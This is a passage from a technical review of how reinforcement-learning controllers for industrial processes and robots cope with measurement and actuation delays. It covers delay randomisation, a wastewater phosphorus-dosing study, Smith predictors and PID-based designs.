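J(π) = E_(d ~ p) [ E [ Σ γ^t · r_(t+1) | π, d ] ]

The inner average is over many runs with the same delay d, and the outer average is over delays drawn from the distribution p. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2017) used an objective of this form for 95 physical parameters at once.

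The shape of the delay distribution p matters as well as its range. A uniform distribution gives a delay that occurs once a month the same weight as one that occurs every minute. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two ways to avoid setting the distribution by hand. One widens the ranges as the policy improves, and the other adjusts them until simulated runs match recorded ones. An engineer could use a timing log to apply the second method to latency.

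### One cautious gain, or a different response for each delay

A policy whose only input is the latest measurement must respond to that measurement in the same way whether the delay is short or long. The tank with late orders shows how much this worsens control. Suppose the delay is 0, 1 or 2 steps with equal probability and stays fixed for an episode, while random disturbances with standard deviation σ change the level at every step. A linear policy without memory has only one adjustable parameter, the gain g in u = −g · x. The squared error, averaged over the three delays, is smallest at g = 0.36. The table gives the standard deviation of the level error.

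| Delay (steps) | Trained without delay (g = 1) | Best single gain (g = 0.36) | Policy that knows the delay and its past orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 1.30σ | 1.00σ |
| 1 | grows without limit | 1.58σ | 1.41σ |
| 2 | grows without limit | 2.02σ | 1.73σ |

The single gain removes the instability at both delays, but when there is no delay the error is 30% larger than it needs to be.

A policy with memory can do better because it can infer the delay from past data. If the policy orders a drop of 1 cm and the disturbances are around 0.1 cm, the step at which the level falls shows how long the delay is. From then on, the policy can subtract the right number of pending orders. The memory can be recurrent or a list of past levels and actions, provided the list is long enough.

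But a wrong estimate of the delay is dangerous. Suppose the policy assumes a delay of two steps, adds its last two commands to the measured error, and corrects either all or half of the result.

| True delay (steps) | Removes all of the predicted error | Removes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | oscillation grows 15% per step | settles |
| 1 | oscillation grows 21% per step | settles |
| 2 | settles | settles |
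| 3 | oscillation grows 18% per step | settles |

Overestimating the delay is as harmful as underestimating it. A policy trained on several delays can therefore achieve a higher reward by making partial corrections at first and larger ones after it has observed the process respond.

A policy can estimate the delay faster when it moves the valve further. In the heater loop, dead times of 13 and 23 seconds produce temperature responses that differ by at most 0.28 °C after a 1% valve step, which is easy to see with sensor noise of 0.05 °C. After a 0.1% step, the difference is at most 0.03 °C, and the policy would need many such moves to detect it. During a quiet night shift with only small valve moves, a policy may therefore have no good estimate of the delay, although it will need one when the next upset arrives.

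Time stamps are a simpler solution for communication latency. With them, the policy doesn't have to infer the age of each measurement. It still needs memory for delays that time stamps don't capture, such as transport time in a pipe or the lag of a coated electrode.

### Delays that last and delays that change at every step

Drawing the delay once per episode produces quite different training data from redrawing it at every step, even when the range is the same. If the delay stays fixed within each episode, the data include whole oscillations at the longest delay, and the policy can learn to identify the current delay. But the data never include readings that arrive out of order or at uneven intervals.

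Drawing the delay independently at each step teaches the policy to cope with those irregularities. However, the policy cannot learn to predict the next delay from earlier ones, and it rarely sees a long run of late data. If delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps are equally likely, the chance of drawing the longest delay ten times in a row is one in 59,049. Ten steps is roughly one period of the tank's oscillation at that delay.

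Training with a reading delay that changes independently at every step can hide an unstable policy. Under these delays, the tank with a policy without memory is stable for gains up to about 0.95, but with a constant delay of two steps the limit is 0.618. A policy with g = 0.7 would do tolerably in training, with an error of 1.82σ compared with 1.57σ for the best gain. On a plant with a constant two-step delay, its oscillation would grow by about 40% per cycle.

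Transport time changes over hours as the flow changes, whereas network delay may differ from one message to the next, with occasional bursts. In their simulator, Peng and colleagues drew masses, friction and damping once per episode but redrew the time between actions at every step, as a simple model of latency. The equivalent for a process controller is to draw the dead time once per episode and add network delays replayed from stretches of a recorded log.

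Xia and colleagues consider random delays harder than constant ones because measurements are more likely to drop out. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), which trained a humanoid robot, also found training difficult when every simulated environment had a random delay. It instead used a simple form of delay randomisation, with a constant delay of one step in half of the environments and no delay in the rest. This made training faster and still stopped the real robot from jittering.

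### Phosphorus removal at a Danish plant

*Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of the method in process control, which concerned the wastewater plant in Agtrup that serves the Danish town of Kolding. The plant removes part of its phosphorus by adding an iron salt before the biological tanks and polyaluminium chloride after them. Too much salt wastes chemicals, while too little leaves phosphate in the outlet, for which the plant pays a tax of about 184 kroner per kilogram. The effect of a dose appears after a delay that varies.

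The researchers had no equations for the process, so they trained a simulator on about two years of plant records. It was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that predicted the next state of the plant from past states and doses. The controllers were soft actor-critic agents, which learn from stored experience and receive a bonus for trying varied actions. The reward at each step was

r = −(chemical cost + phosphorus tax) · (1 + P)

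where the penalty P grows exponentially with the phosphate concentration and becomes severe above the target.

Sixteen simulated environments ran in parallel, with fixed and random starting points and episode lengths. Buffers around the simulator delayed both actions and observations. The study compared three training conditions.

| Agent | Delay at each training step | Agent's inputs |
|---|---|---|
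| No delay | None | Plant state |
| Constant delay | The longest delay in each range | Plant state, past actions, both delays |
| Random delay | A new random delay from each range | Plant state, past actions, both delays |

After training, Mohammadi and colleagues ran the best agent of each kind in the simulator, starting from the plant's recorded state on 15 September 2022. The test lasted about 720 steps, which is one day if each step matches the plant's two-minute sampling interval. For comparison, they also fed the simulator the doses that the plant's own controller had given that day. They describe this controller as a PID controller.

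| Controller | Mean phosphate (mg/L) | Deviation from target | Chemicals (kr) | Phosphorus tax (kr) | Total cost (kr) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PID doses | 0.98 | 24.2% | 503 | 2,421 | 2,925 | −7,275 |
| No delay | 0.85 | 19.2% | 2,850 | 2,127 | 4,977 | −6,941 |
| Constant delay | 0.69 | 9.8% | 2,091 | 1,781 | 3,871 | −4,971 |
| Random delay | 0.62 | 5.6% | 1,074 | 1,579 | 2,653 | −3,294 |

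The agent trained with random delays performed best on every measure except chemical cost. Compared with the recorded doses, it cut mean phosphate by 36%, the deviation from target by 77% and the total cost by 9%. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that training should include random delays because delays at real plants vary.

The results support a weaker conclusion, because the three agents differed in more than their delays. Only the two agents trained with delays received their past actions as inputs. The simulator's next state depends on a long history of doses, so those inputs would be useful even without an added delay. The training curves also suggest that the inputs helped, because the agent trained without delay earned the lowest reward even though its environment should have been the easiest. An added delay can't raise the best achievable return. Training a fourth agent with past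 actions as inputs but no added delay would have shown how much of the gain came from the inputs.

The comparison between constant and random delay is fairer, since both agents had the same inputs. But the constant delay was always the longest in the range, so the random delays were shorter on average. The random-delay agent may have learned more because its actions took effect sooner. Training another agent at a constant delay equal to the average random delay would have separated the effect of randomness from that of shorter delays.

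The study doesn't state the delay ranges or which delays applied during the test. If each agent was tested under its own training condition, the table compares results from three different tasks. There is slight evidence of this, because dividing each total reward by the reported average reward gives 720 steps for the recorded doses and the no-delay agent, but about 734 for the two delay-trained agents. The test therefore can't show how a policy performs under a delay it was not trained for, which is what an engineer would want to know.

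The comparison with the plant's controller is even weaker. The controller's doses came from the log, so they could not respond when the simulated phosphate differed from the recorded phosphate, as a real feedback controller's doses would have. Mohammadi and colleagues also write that the agents used less chemical, but their cost figures show that all three spent more on chemicals. The random-delay agent spent five times as much as the plant on iron salt and somewhat less on the more expensive aluminium salt. It saved money overall because the phosphorus tax fell by more than the chemical bill rose.

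The random delays changed at every step (jitter), and the agent received their exact current values. At a treatment plant, much of the delay comes from water moving through tanks, so it would change slowly and nobody would know it exactly.

### What the learned simulator leaves uncertain

In an earlier study, *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control*, Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues (2024) from the same group tested how far such a simulator can be trusted. They fitted six kinds of network to nineteen months of data from the plant. All predicted the next step with an accuracy above 97%, but errors accumulated when each prediction became the input for the next. The LSTM's predictions followed the process at first and then drifted towards a constant value, while those of transformer-type networks kept varying but often strayed far from the true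 values. None of the networks reproduced sudden changes, some of which may have been sensor faults. The later control study used an improved LSTM.

A simulator can predict single steps accurately and still get the timing of the process wrong. Suppose a deviation in phosphate shrinks by 1% per step in the plant and by 2% in the simulator. Each one-step prediction is off by only 1% of the deviation, but after 100 steps 37% of the original deviation remains in the plant and 13% in the simulator. The simulator's time constant is half the true one, and randomising the communication delay during training doesn't correct it.

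The plant's records also create a difficulty. Its controller doses in proportion to the difference between the phosphate measurement and its setpoint, so high doses tend to accompany high phosphate in the data. A network trained on these records can partly learn the controller's reaction to phosphate instead of the dose's effect on it. The usual remedy is to add small dose changes that don't depend on the measurement, then compare when the simulator and the plant respond. The measured delay between a change and its effect would also be a firmer basis for the range of delays used in training.

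*Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System* (2024) documents plant records sampled at intervals of 1 to 5 minutes, so values in neighbouring columns can differ in age by more than a control step.

No published trial of the delay-trained agents on the plant itself appears to exist. In other work on chemical dosing, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* compares three actor-critic algorithms for a municipal plant. Purecontrol, a vendor, says in *Phosphorus removal of wastewater* that its reinforcement learning dosing system had run for six months in the French city region of Grand Besançon and saved 30% of the ferric chloride. This suggests that learned dosing can run on a real plant, but gives no limit on the delay such a system can tolerate.

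In the closest physical test of training over many simulated processes, *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) trained a level controller on an ensemble of simulated models and then ran it on a real pair of cascaded water tanks in a laboratory. It found that the policy needed both the ensemble and the accumulated error as an input to track setpoints accurately over a range of process parameters. Because the aim was accurate tracking, the result is stronger evidence for randomised training in general than for randomised delay.

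### A tuning agent for many dead times

A different design leaves the valve to a PI controller and lets the learned policy adjust the controller's two settings. McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, trained such an agent entirely in simulation. For each episode, they drew a new first-order-plus-dead-time process from these ranges:

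| Quantity | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Process gain K | 0.25 | 1 |
| Time constant τ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dead time as a share of τ | 0 | 1 |

The process stayed the same throughout an episode, so the agent could learn to identify it. The agent received the two PI settings, the current error and the accumulated error, and a recurrent network carried information from one update to the next. The critic also received the true gain, time constant and dead time. The setpoint switched between 1 and −1 every 11 time units, and the agent adjusted the settings every 2.75 units. It was penalised for the squared distance from an ideal response with a time constant of 2τ, and for changing the settings.

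The trained agent found good settings across the whole range. For a process with a dead time of 0.2τ, it chose a controller gain of 0.876, compared with 0.909 from the SIMC rule. In its worst case it erred on the cautious side, with a gain of 1.227 instead of 1.667. The settings came within 10% of their final values after one setpoint change for fast processes with a high gain, and after 13 changes for slow processes with a low gain. McClement and colleagues note that this speed depends on the size of the setpoint change, which agrees with the heater calculation above.

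Two combinations of the network's hidden values explained 98% of the differences between processes and corresponded to the gain and the time constant. The hidden values started out in the region associated with a high process gain, so the agent began with small control moves and made larger ones as it learned about the process.

This evidence doesn't show that the agent identified the dead time. In the analysis of the hidden values, the ratio of dead time to time constant was nearly constant, so the two changed together. In tests where the process changed during operation, McClement and colleagues varied the time constant and the gain, but not the dead time alone.

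The agent didn't need to recognise the dead time to avoid instability, because the target response is slow. A PI controller tuned for that response on the assumption of zero dead time would give a loop transfer function of e^(−θs)/(2τs), which keeps the closed loop stable for dead times up to πτ. Training only covered dead times up to τ. Much of the robustness therefore came from the slow target response, and a designer who demands faster control can't expect the same result.

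#### Making a slow tank look familiar

The agent receives no information about how many seconds pass between updates, so McClement and colleagues could apply it to a simulated tank much slower than any process in training. Near its operating point, the tank has a gain of 1.7, a time constant of 55 seconds and a dead time of 13 seconds, the same as the heater loop. They assumed that an engineer had only a rough model of the tank, with a gain of 1.2, a time constant of 30 seconds and no dead time.

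The geometric midpoint of the training range for the time constant is 0.5. Setting the update interval to 30/0.5 = 60 seconds placed the estimated time constant of 30 seconds at that midpoint. The true time constant of 55 seconds then became 55/60 = 0.92, which is still within the range. Scaling the controller's output in the same way moved the true gain to 0.71. Either estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of two. The dead time became 0.22, or 24% of the time constant, and needed no separate correction, because rescaling time leaves that ratio unchanged.

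The agent reached reasonable settings after one setpoint change, in about four minutes, and measurement noise of ±1 cm made little difference.

Anyone copying the method needs to check the update interval. The calculation treats 60 seconds as one unit of training time, but the agent updated every 2.75 units in training, so it should update every 165 seconds on the tank. If it actually updates every 60 seconds, the tank looks like a process with a time constant of 2.5, well outside the training range.

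Rescaling also can't help with a process whose dead time exceeds its time constant. Many flow loops behind a slow connection are like this, as is the extrusion line with its distant gauges. McClement and colleagues suggest widening the training range for such processes. A sequel, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (McClement, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), kept the dead-time range but added a second lag and the derivative setting of a PID controller. The agent again did well over most of the range but was too cautious for fast processes with a low gain.

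### Random latency in robots

Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, and it did about as well on a real arm. The policy was recurrent, and they report that policies with memory coped with more variation than feedforward ones. They randomised 95 parameters, including the action interval, so the success can't be credited specifically to randomising that interval.

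In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) examined latency separately. They trained a four-legged robot to trot and pace without any randomisation, then added latency until it could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. In simulation the limit was 17 milliseconds for both gaits, and on the real robot it was 16. The robot's actual latency was usually below 4 milliseconds, so these policies walked without being trained for latency. They also trained policies with latencies drawn from 0 to 20 milliseconds, together with random mass, inertia and joint-controller gain.

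Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. Randomising parameters helped when those parameters had caused problems, but otherwise it made policies conservative and added little robustness. Other design choices, such as omitting velocity measurements or using overly stiff joint controllers, could matter more than randomisation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports a similar lesson from a 2018 quadruped. Randomising the physics alone did not make its policy work on the real robot. The researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

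By 2026, random delay had become routine in training walking robots, often with a separate range for each signal. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) delays motor commands by up to 3 milliseconds but terrain images by up to 100, because image processing is much slower. *QuadKAN* (2025) varies the timing of camera and joint data separately, so that the policy learns to combine inputs of different ages. *KiRAS* (2026) and *MorFiC* (2026) randomise action delays for four-legged robots, and *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies action delays and the age of terrain height data.

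| Study | Delay in training |
|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0–20 ms |
| *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* | none or one control step, half of the environments each |
| *No More Blind Spots* | commands up to 3 ms, terrain up to 100 ms |
| *KiRAS* | 0–15 ms, within a 20 ms control interval |
| *MorFiC* | up to 6 time steps |
| *Remember Where You Walk* | terrain up to 60 ms, plus random action delay |

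Most of these studies vary delay together with friction, mass and other quantities, so a robot's success at walking afterwards doesn't show which of them mattered. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* is more informative because it describes simulated delay as essential for preventing jitter. The CALF experiment also isolated timing, and found that training with random delays and message loss greatly improved performance on a bad connection but slightly reduced it under perfect conditions.

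A process engineer can also use separate delay ranges, giving a thermocouple, a chromatograph and a valve command each their own delay in the simulator. The millisecond limits and success rates don't apply to process control.

### Does randomisation prevent oscillation?

Training with randomised delays is meant to prevent the oscillation that occurs when a policy's corrections don't suit the actual delay. If training covers every delay the plant can produce, and the policy's inputs are enough to identify the current one, the policy should make suitable corrections. Randomisation is worthwhile if it also causes only a small loss of performance at the usual delay.

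#### Whether the range covers the plant

A policy is not guaranteed to be stable at delays outside the range it was trained on. The tank policy with g = 0.36, trained on delays of up to two steps, happens to be stable at three steps but is unstable at four. The more aggressive policy, which uses its pending orders to make predictions, already fails at three. Memory therefore improves control within the training range but can make delays just beyond it more dangerous.

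If the process gain varies too, training must include episodes that combine long delays with high gains, not just a wide range of delays. When the heater's valve has twice its normal effect, its PI controller tolerates only about a quarter of the usual added delay. If delay and gain vary independently and uniformly, only 1% of episodes have both in the top tenth of their ranges.

Averaging over all episodes gives little weight to rare, difficult combinations of delays. Suppose a cautious policy has a penalty of 1 in every episode, while a more aggressive one has a penalty of 0.9 in 99% of episodes but oscillates in the rest, with a penalty of 10. The aggressive policy averages 0.991, so training selects it. A designer can draw the difficult combinations more often or minimise the penalty in the worst few percent of episodes. Either change makes the policy more cautious everywhere, and the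 controller still needs to be tested at the worst combination against a fixed acceptance limit.

#### Whether the policy can tell delays apart

A policy that receives time stamps can calculate its latency, and one with memory can estimate the dead time after a large enough valve movement. Changes in delay are harder to detect while the loop is quiet. For example, a coating can build up on a pH electrode for a week and slow its response without any disturbance to reveal the change. The policy then responds to the next upset using an outdated estimate.

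Small deliberate valve movements would keep the estimate current but would disturb the product somewhat. Alternatively, the training episodes can contain long quiet periods followed by a change in delay and a large upset. The policy can then learn to return to cautious corrections when its information is old. It can't learn this from episodes that keep the same delay throughout and change the setpoint every few minutes.

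#### Whether the loss at the usual delay is acceptable

For a policy without memory, the loss can be considerable, as with the tank's 30%. The heater example provides a comparable figure for PI control. After a disturbance equivalent to 1% of valve travel, the accumulated error is 44 °C·seconds with the SIMC settings for 13 seconds of dead time. Tuning for the 6.7 seconds that a detour outside the DCS may add raises the error to 67 °C·seconds, and tuning for 20 added seconds raises it to 112. The loop has this larger error after every such disturbance, even when the connection is fast.

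Wikman and colleagues make the same objection to methods that hold every action until the longest delay has passed, which they call overly conservative when most delays are short. Measuring the delay before training reduces the range that has to be randomised. An engineer who measures a steady latency of 5 seconds should train at 5 seconds and randomise only what remains uncertain after measurement. A policy with memory recovers some of the remaining performance loss, but only after it has identified the delay.

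It is still unclear whether a simpler controller would do as well. A PI controller tuned for the longest delay also avoids the oscillation, needs no simulator and has a margin that an engineer can calculate. A learned policy's extra complexity is justified only if it controls better at the shorter delays or does something a PI controller can't, such as balancing two chemicals against a tax. The wastewater study couldn't answer this question because its PID doses came from a log. McClement and colleagues' agent came close to the SIMC settings without being given the process model, which saves an engineer the step test but doesn't improve on the SIMC rule.

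## Predictors and other ways to handle delay

Randomised training changes the simulator, but engineers can also handle delay by changing the structure of the controller. They can use a process model to give the policy an estimate of what the plant would be doing without the delay, or they can remove the policy from the fast loop.

### The Smith predictor

O. J. M. Smith published the oldest of these remedies in 1957. A Smith predictor runs two copies of a process model beside the plant and feeds both with the controller's actions. One copy includes the dead time and the other does not. In place of the raw measurement, the controller receives

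feedback = measured output − delayed model output + undelayed model output

Suppose the heater's valve opens by 5% at time zero. Ten seconds later, neither the measured temperature nor the delayed model has moved, but the undelayed model has risen by 1.41 °C. The feedback is therefore 1.41 °C, and the controller does not need to repeat its correction. After 20 seconds, the measurement and the delayed model have both risen by 1.02 °C and cancel, so the feedback equals the undelayed model's rise of 2.59 °C. If a disturbance has warmed the liquid by another 0.3 °C, the measurement has risen by 1.32 °C and the feedback is 2.89 °C, which includes the full disturbance.

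The tank policy that added its pending orders to the measured level error was also a Smith predictor, because the pending orders are exactly the difference between the two models.

Let G be the process without its dead time, D = e^(−θs) the dead time, C the controller and r the setpoint. If the model is perfect, the feedback is

y_f = G·D·u − G·D·u + G·u = G·u

Substituting this into u = C·(r − y_f) gives

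y = D · C·G/(1 + C·G) · r

The denominator, which determines stability, no longer contains the dead time. But the factor D still multiplies the whole response, so the heater's temperature starts to move 13 seconds after a setpoint change, and a correction for a disturbance takes 13 seconds to affect it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* applies this structure to a policy trained without delay. This is useful in a plant because engineers can adjust the dead-time setting when the pipework changes, without retraining the policy. The setting should cover only the delay absent from training, so it should exclude the average hold delay that the simulator already includes.

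The basic structure can leave a lasting error on processes that ramp. Suppose a leak lowers the tank by 0.1 cm per step, orders take effect two steps late, and the controller has integral action. To hold the level, the valve must add 0.1 cm at every step, so pending orders always total 0.2 cm. The controller brings the level plus pending orders to the setpoint, so the level itself settles 0.2 cm too low. Modified predictors exist for such processes.

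### When the predictor has the wrong delay

If the plant's dead time differs from the model's by δ seconds, the measurement and the delayed model no longer cancel. The remainder goes around the loop again. Let Φ = C·G/(1 + C·G) be the closed-loop response without delay. On each pass, the remainder multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

|Φ(ω)| · 2·|sin(ω·δ/2)|

If this is below 1 at every frequency, the extra loop cannot sustain an oscillation. Since 2·|sin(ω·δ/2)| is never larger than ω·|δ|, Wafi obtains a simple sufficient condition:

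|δ| · (largest value of ω·|Φ(ω)|) < 1

For a closed loop with a single time constant λ, Φ = 1/(λs + 1), and ω·|Φ(ω)| rises towards 1/λ as the frequency grows. The condition becomes

|δ| < λ

A loop designed to respond in 10 seconds can therefore tolerate any delay error below 10 seconds.

The engineer sets λ through the controller gain. For the heater with an integral time of 55 seconds, λ is 26 seconds at the original PI gain and is inversely proportional to the gain. The last column below comes from solving the loop equation exactly for a plant whose dead time is longer than the model's.

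| λ (s) | Gain relative to the original PI | Accumulated error after a 1% disturbance (°C·s) | Added delay tolerated without a predictor (s) | Delay error guaranteed safe (s) | Exact limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 66 | 27.8 | 26 | 50 |
| 13 | 2 | 44 | 7.4 | 13 | 31 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 33 | unstable already | 6.5 | 21 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 27 | unstable already | 2.6 | 3.9 |

At the original gain, the predictor makes the heater much harder to destabilise but worse at rejecting disturbances, since the PI controller alone accumulates an error of only 44 °C·seconds. The predictor is worth using only if the engineer also raises the gain. Lowering λ to 6.5 seconds cuts the accumulated error by a quarter and leaves a comfortable tolerance. Lowering it further to 2.6 seconds reduces the error only a little more and removes nearly all of that tolerance. When λ is below about a third of the dead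 time, a plant that is faster than the model can also oscillate. At λ = 2.6 seconds, the limit in that direction is 4.2 seconds, and a rise in production that shortens the transport time could exceed it.

A policy trained without delay may behave as if λ were a second or two, and a predictor with a slightly wrong delay would then make it oscillate. The same trade-off explains why only one of the two tank policies that assumed a two-step delay oscillated when that delay was wrong. That policy removed the whole predicted error, so its λ was near zero, while the other removed half, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 steps.

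Gain errors reduce the delay error for which the small-gain calculation guarantees stability. If the process responds 50% more strongly than the model, the guarantee holds for delay errors up to 0.82λ. If it responds twice as strongly, as the heater's valve does at low flow, the calculation can't guarantee stability even with no delay error.

Wafi also describes a way to estimate the delay from recorded data. The method runs the model on the recorded actions, compares its output with the recorded output, and shifts the model's delay in the direction that reduces the squared difference. The estimate converges to the true delay if the model is exact, the starting value is close enough, and the valve moved enough during the recording. The proof covers only a fixed recording, so it doesn't show that a predictor can safely update its delay while controlling the plant. The study's simulations did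 not include this case.

### Neural networks and unstable processes

The bound does not certify a neural network, because its derivation treats the controller as linear, with one Φ for every situation. If a policy's slope varies from half to three times the heater's PI gains, its λ varies from 52 to 8.7 seconds. An engineer can calculate the bound at each operating point, but it then covers only small deviations around that point. The bound also leaves out the sticking valve that Wafi included in the simulations. The separate stability test allows for a nonlinear policy but applies to a loop without the predictor.

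The bound assumes that the process and the model are each stable without control, so unstable processes need a separate analysis. A Smith predictor on an unstable process contains an unstable model. Any small disturbance creates a difference between the process and the model, and that difference then grows whatever the controller does. In Wafi's unstable example, which has a time constant of 156 seconds, it would grow a hundredfold in 12 minutes. This growth does not appear in the denominator 1 + C·G because the growing terms cancel in the algebra.

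It is therefore awkward that the study shows predictor responses only for the unstable process. The policy tracked the setpoint about equally well at every delay shown, which it could not do without the predictor. But the runs were short, and Wafi describes them as evidence of successful tracking in the tested cases, not a guarantee. For a stable process, the theory supports the predictor more firmly than these simulations do.

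A safer design for an unstable process restarts the prediction from each new measurement and uses the stored actions to simulate only the dead time, so model errors can grow only over that period. With 50 seconds of dead time, an error in Wafi's example would grow by a factor of 1.4 before the next measurement corrected it.

### Learning the process and inserting the delay

Chen and colleagues make predictions in this way with a model learned from data. Their algorithm, Delay-Aware Trajectory Sampling, learns only the undelayed response of the process and inserts the known delay as a queue of pending actions. At each control interval the algorithm goes through four steps:

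1. Start from the latest measured state.
2. Run the learned model through the pending actions to predict the state in which a new action will take effect.
3. Draw many candidate action sequences from that point, score them with the model, and draw new candidates near the best ones.
4. Add the first action of the best sequence to the queue.

The model is an ensemble of neural networks that predict a range of outcomes, so the search accounts for uncertainty in both the predicted state and the plan.

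If the delay changes, the learned model remains valid and only the length of the queue changes. To test this, Chen and colleagues learned models of a simulated pendulum under one delay and used them under others. They compared them with Real-Time Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and had to be retrained for each delay. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better.

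| Delay in use (steps) | Model learned at 1 step | Model learned at 8 steps | Real-Time Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 150 | 121 |
| 2 | 164 | 160 | 109 |
| 4 | 160 | 166 | 80 |
| 8 | 163 | 167 | −110 |
| 16 | 153 | 150 | −123 |

A model learned at a one-step delay worked equally well at a delay of 16 steps. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since Chen and colleagues explain that Real-Time Actor-Critic is efficient only at a delay of one step. On a two-legged walking robot, the model-based method also earned far higher rewards than the alternative, but its rewards varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often as large as the average.

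They also tested how much inserting the delay helps. At a one-step delay, they gave the same planning algorithm the augmented state and made it learn everything, including how the queue shifts. On the pendulum and cart-pole, this version did about as well as the one with the delay inserted, but it did much worse on the two walking robots. A version that ignored the delay did worst of all because it attributed each change to the wrong action.

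A process engineer can use the same model, fitted to plant data, with both a fast and a slow connection. The model must still account for the process dead time, either by taking past actions as input or by using the same queue. The planning search must finish within one control interval, which is easier when the interval is 10 seconds than when it is 10 milliseconds.

### Estimating the present state from recorded data

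Plants often have only recorded data, which contain none of the latency that a new controller will face. The DCS logs its own readings and actions, so the log lacks the delay of the data server that a learned controller will use later.

*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with a method called DT-CORL. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives the last available state and the actions sent since then. It predicts every state from that moment up to the present, and the policy acts on the last prediction. Each training example comes from the delay-free records and consists of a state, the actions that followed it and the state reached some steps later. The algorithm also penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions, because the records contain little evidence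 of what other actions would have done.

The tests used simulated robots and data recorded from a moderately good policy. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The comparison method, Belief-CQL, used the same kind of transformer but trained it beforehand and kept it fixed while a standard offline algorithm learned the policy.

| Robot | Method | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
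|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | DT-CORL | 87 | 88 | 87 | 60 | 21 |
| Two-legged walker | Belief-CQL | 87 | 64 | 39 | 7 | 5 |
| One-legged hopper | DT-CORL | 79 | 85 | 72 | 14 | 3 |
| One-legged hopper | Belief-CQL | 75 | 57 | 43 | 9 | 3 |
| Running robot | DT-CORL | 47 | 28 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Running robot | Belief-CQL | 49 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

How long a delay the method could handle depended on the robot. Prediction errors add up from step to step, and at a delay of 16 steps the running robot's score had already collapsed, while the walker's had not changed. The method should work better on a slow, stable process, where prediction errors fade over time, but nobody has tested it on one.

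Belief-CQL and DT-CORL differ in both their learning algorithm and how they train the transformer. A cleaner comparison changed only how the transformer was trained. At a 16-step delay, the average score over four hopper data sets was 98.5 when the transformer was trained together with the policy and 68.3 when it was trained separately.

The method assumes a known, fixed delay. Zhan and colleagues treat a varying delay as if it were always at its maximum. Their policies often did better under random delays than under constant ones, presumably because the random delays were shorter on average. When the maximum delay was 16 steps, the running robot scored 38 under random delays, compared with 6 under constant ones. They name unknown delays and delays that drift over time as open problems. The transformer took about 22 milliseconds to make its predictions, which is negligible for a heater but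 would matter in a loop that runs every 20 milliseconds.

As with the phosphorus simulator, a model trained on plant records may learn the old controller's behavior instead of the process's response.

### Leaving the fast loop in the DCS

The remedies described so far keep the learned controller in the fast loop and compensate for its delay. A plant can avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary PID block in the DCS control the valve and using the learned controller to set that block's gains or setpoint.

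Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tested a gain-setting design on real equipment in a Honeywell laboratory. A pump lifted water into a tank that drained back into a reservoir. One PID loop controlled the level by setting a target flow, and a faster PID loop adjusted the pump speed to reach that flow. The level controller itself was the learned policy, and its four settings were the only trainable weights. A program on a desktop computer read batches of recorded data, improved the settings and saved them for the control software. The PID calculation continued while this program ran, so learning added no delay to the loop.

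The level had a time constant of 301 seconds and a dead time of 9.2 seconds. Training took place on the tanks themselves, without simulation, and performance levelled off after less than 40 minutes. The table compares the average of three training runs with the SIMC rule and with Accutune III, Honeywell's automatic tuner. The errors are relative to the size of the setpoint change.

| Tuning | Integrated absolute error | Overshoot | Settling time (s) |
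|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39 | 6.4% | 127 |
| SIMC rule | 48 | 7.8% | 215 |
| Accutune III | 54 | 9.1% | 160 |

The SIMC settings here used a target closed-loop time constant of 20 seconds, which is gentler than the default, and Accutune needed only about 10 minutes. To check robustness, Lawrence and colleagues repeated the test with the outlet valve half closed and again with the gain of the inner flow loop halved. Averaged over the normal and altered conditions, the error was 43 to 49 for the learned settings, 55 for SIMC and 70 for Accutune. The researchers did not add latency, but with this design, if new settings arrived a minute late, the loop would run on the old ones for another minute.

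In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to set new PID gains at every step. Their simulated reactor has two control loops, one for product concentration and one for volume, and each step lasts 12.5 seconds. On a test with partly unfamiliar setpoints, the combined controller had a reward of −1.33, compared with −1.77 for a PID controller with fixed gains and −2.08 for a network acting directly on the reactor.

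Near the reactor's maximum concentration, further heating destroys product instead of making more, so the process gain shrinks and changes sign. Both the combined controller and the fixed PID controller kept their controller gains high in this region, which made them unstable. The combined controller's reward was −4.04 and the fixed PID controller's was −6.81. After additional training that included this region, the network lowered the controller gain and the combined controller's reward rose to −2.07. A PID layer therefore doesn't guarantee stability if the network selects the wrong gains.

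In this study the network and the PID calculation run together, but a plant could separate them. The PID formula includes the time step, so the DCS could run it every second while the network updated the gains less often. The formula also computes changes in the output, so a sudden change of gain does not make the valve jump. Late gain updates would do harm only if the operating point moved faster than the updates.

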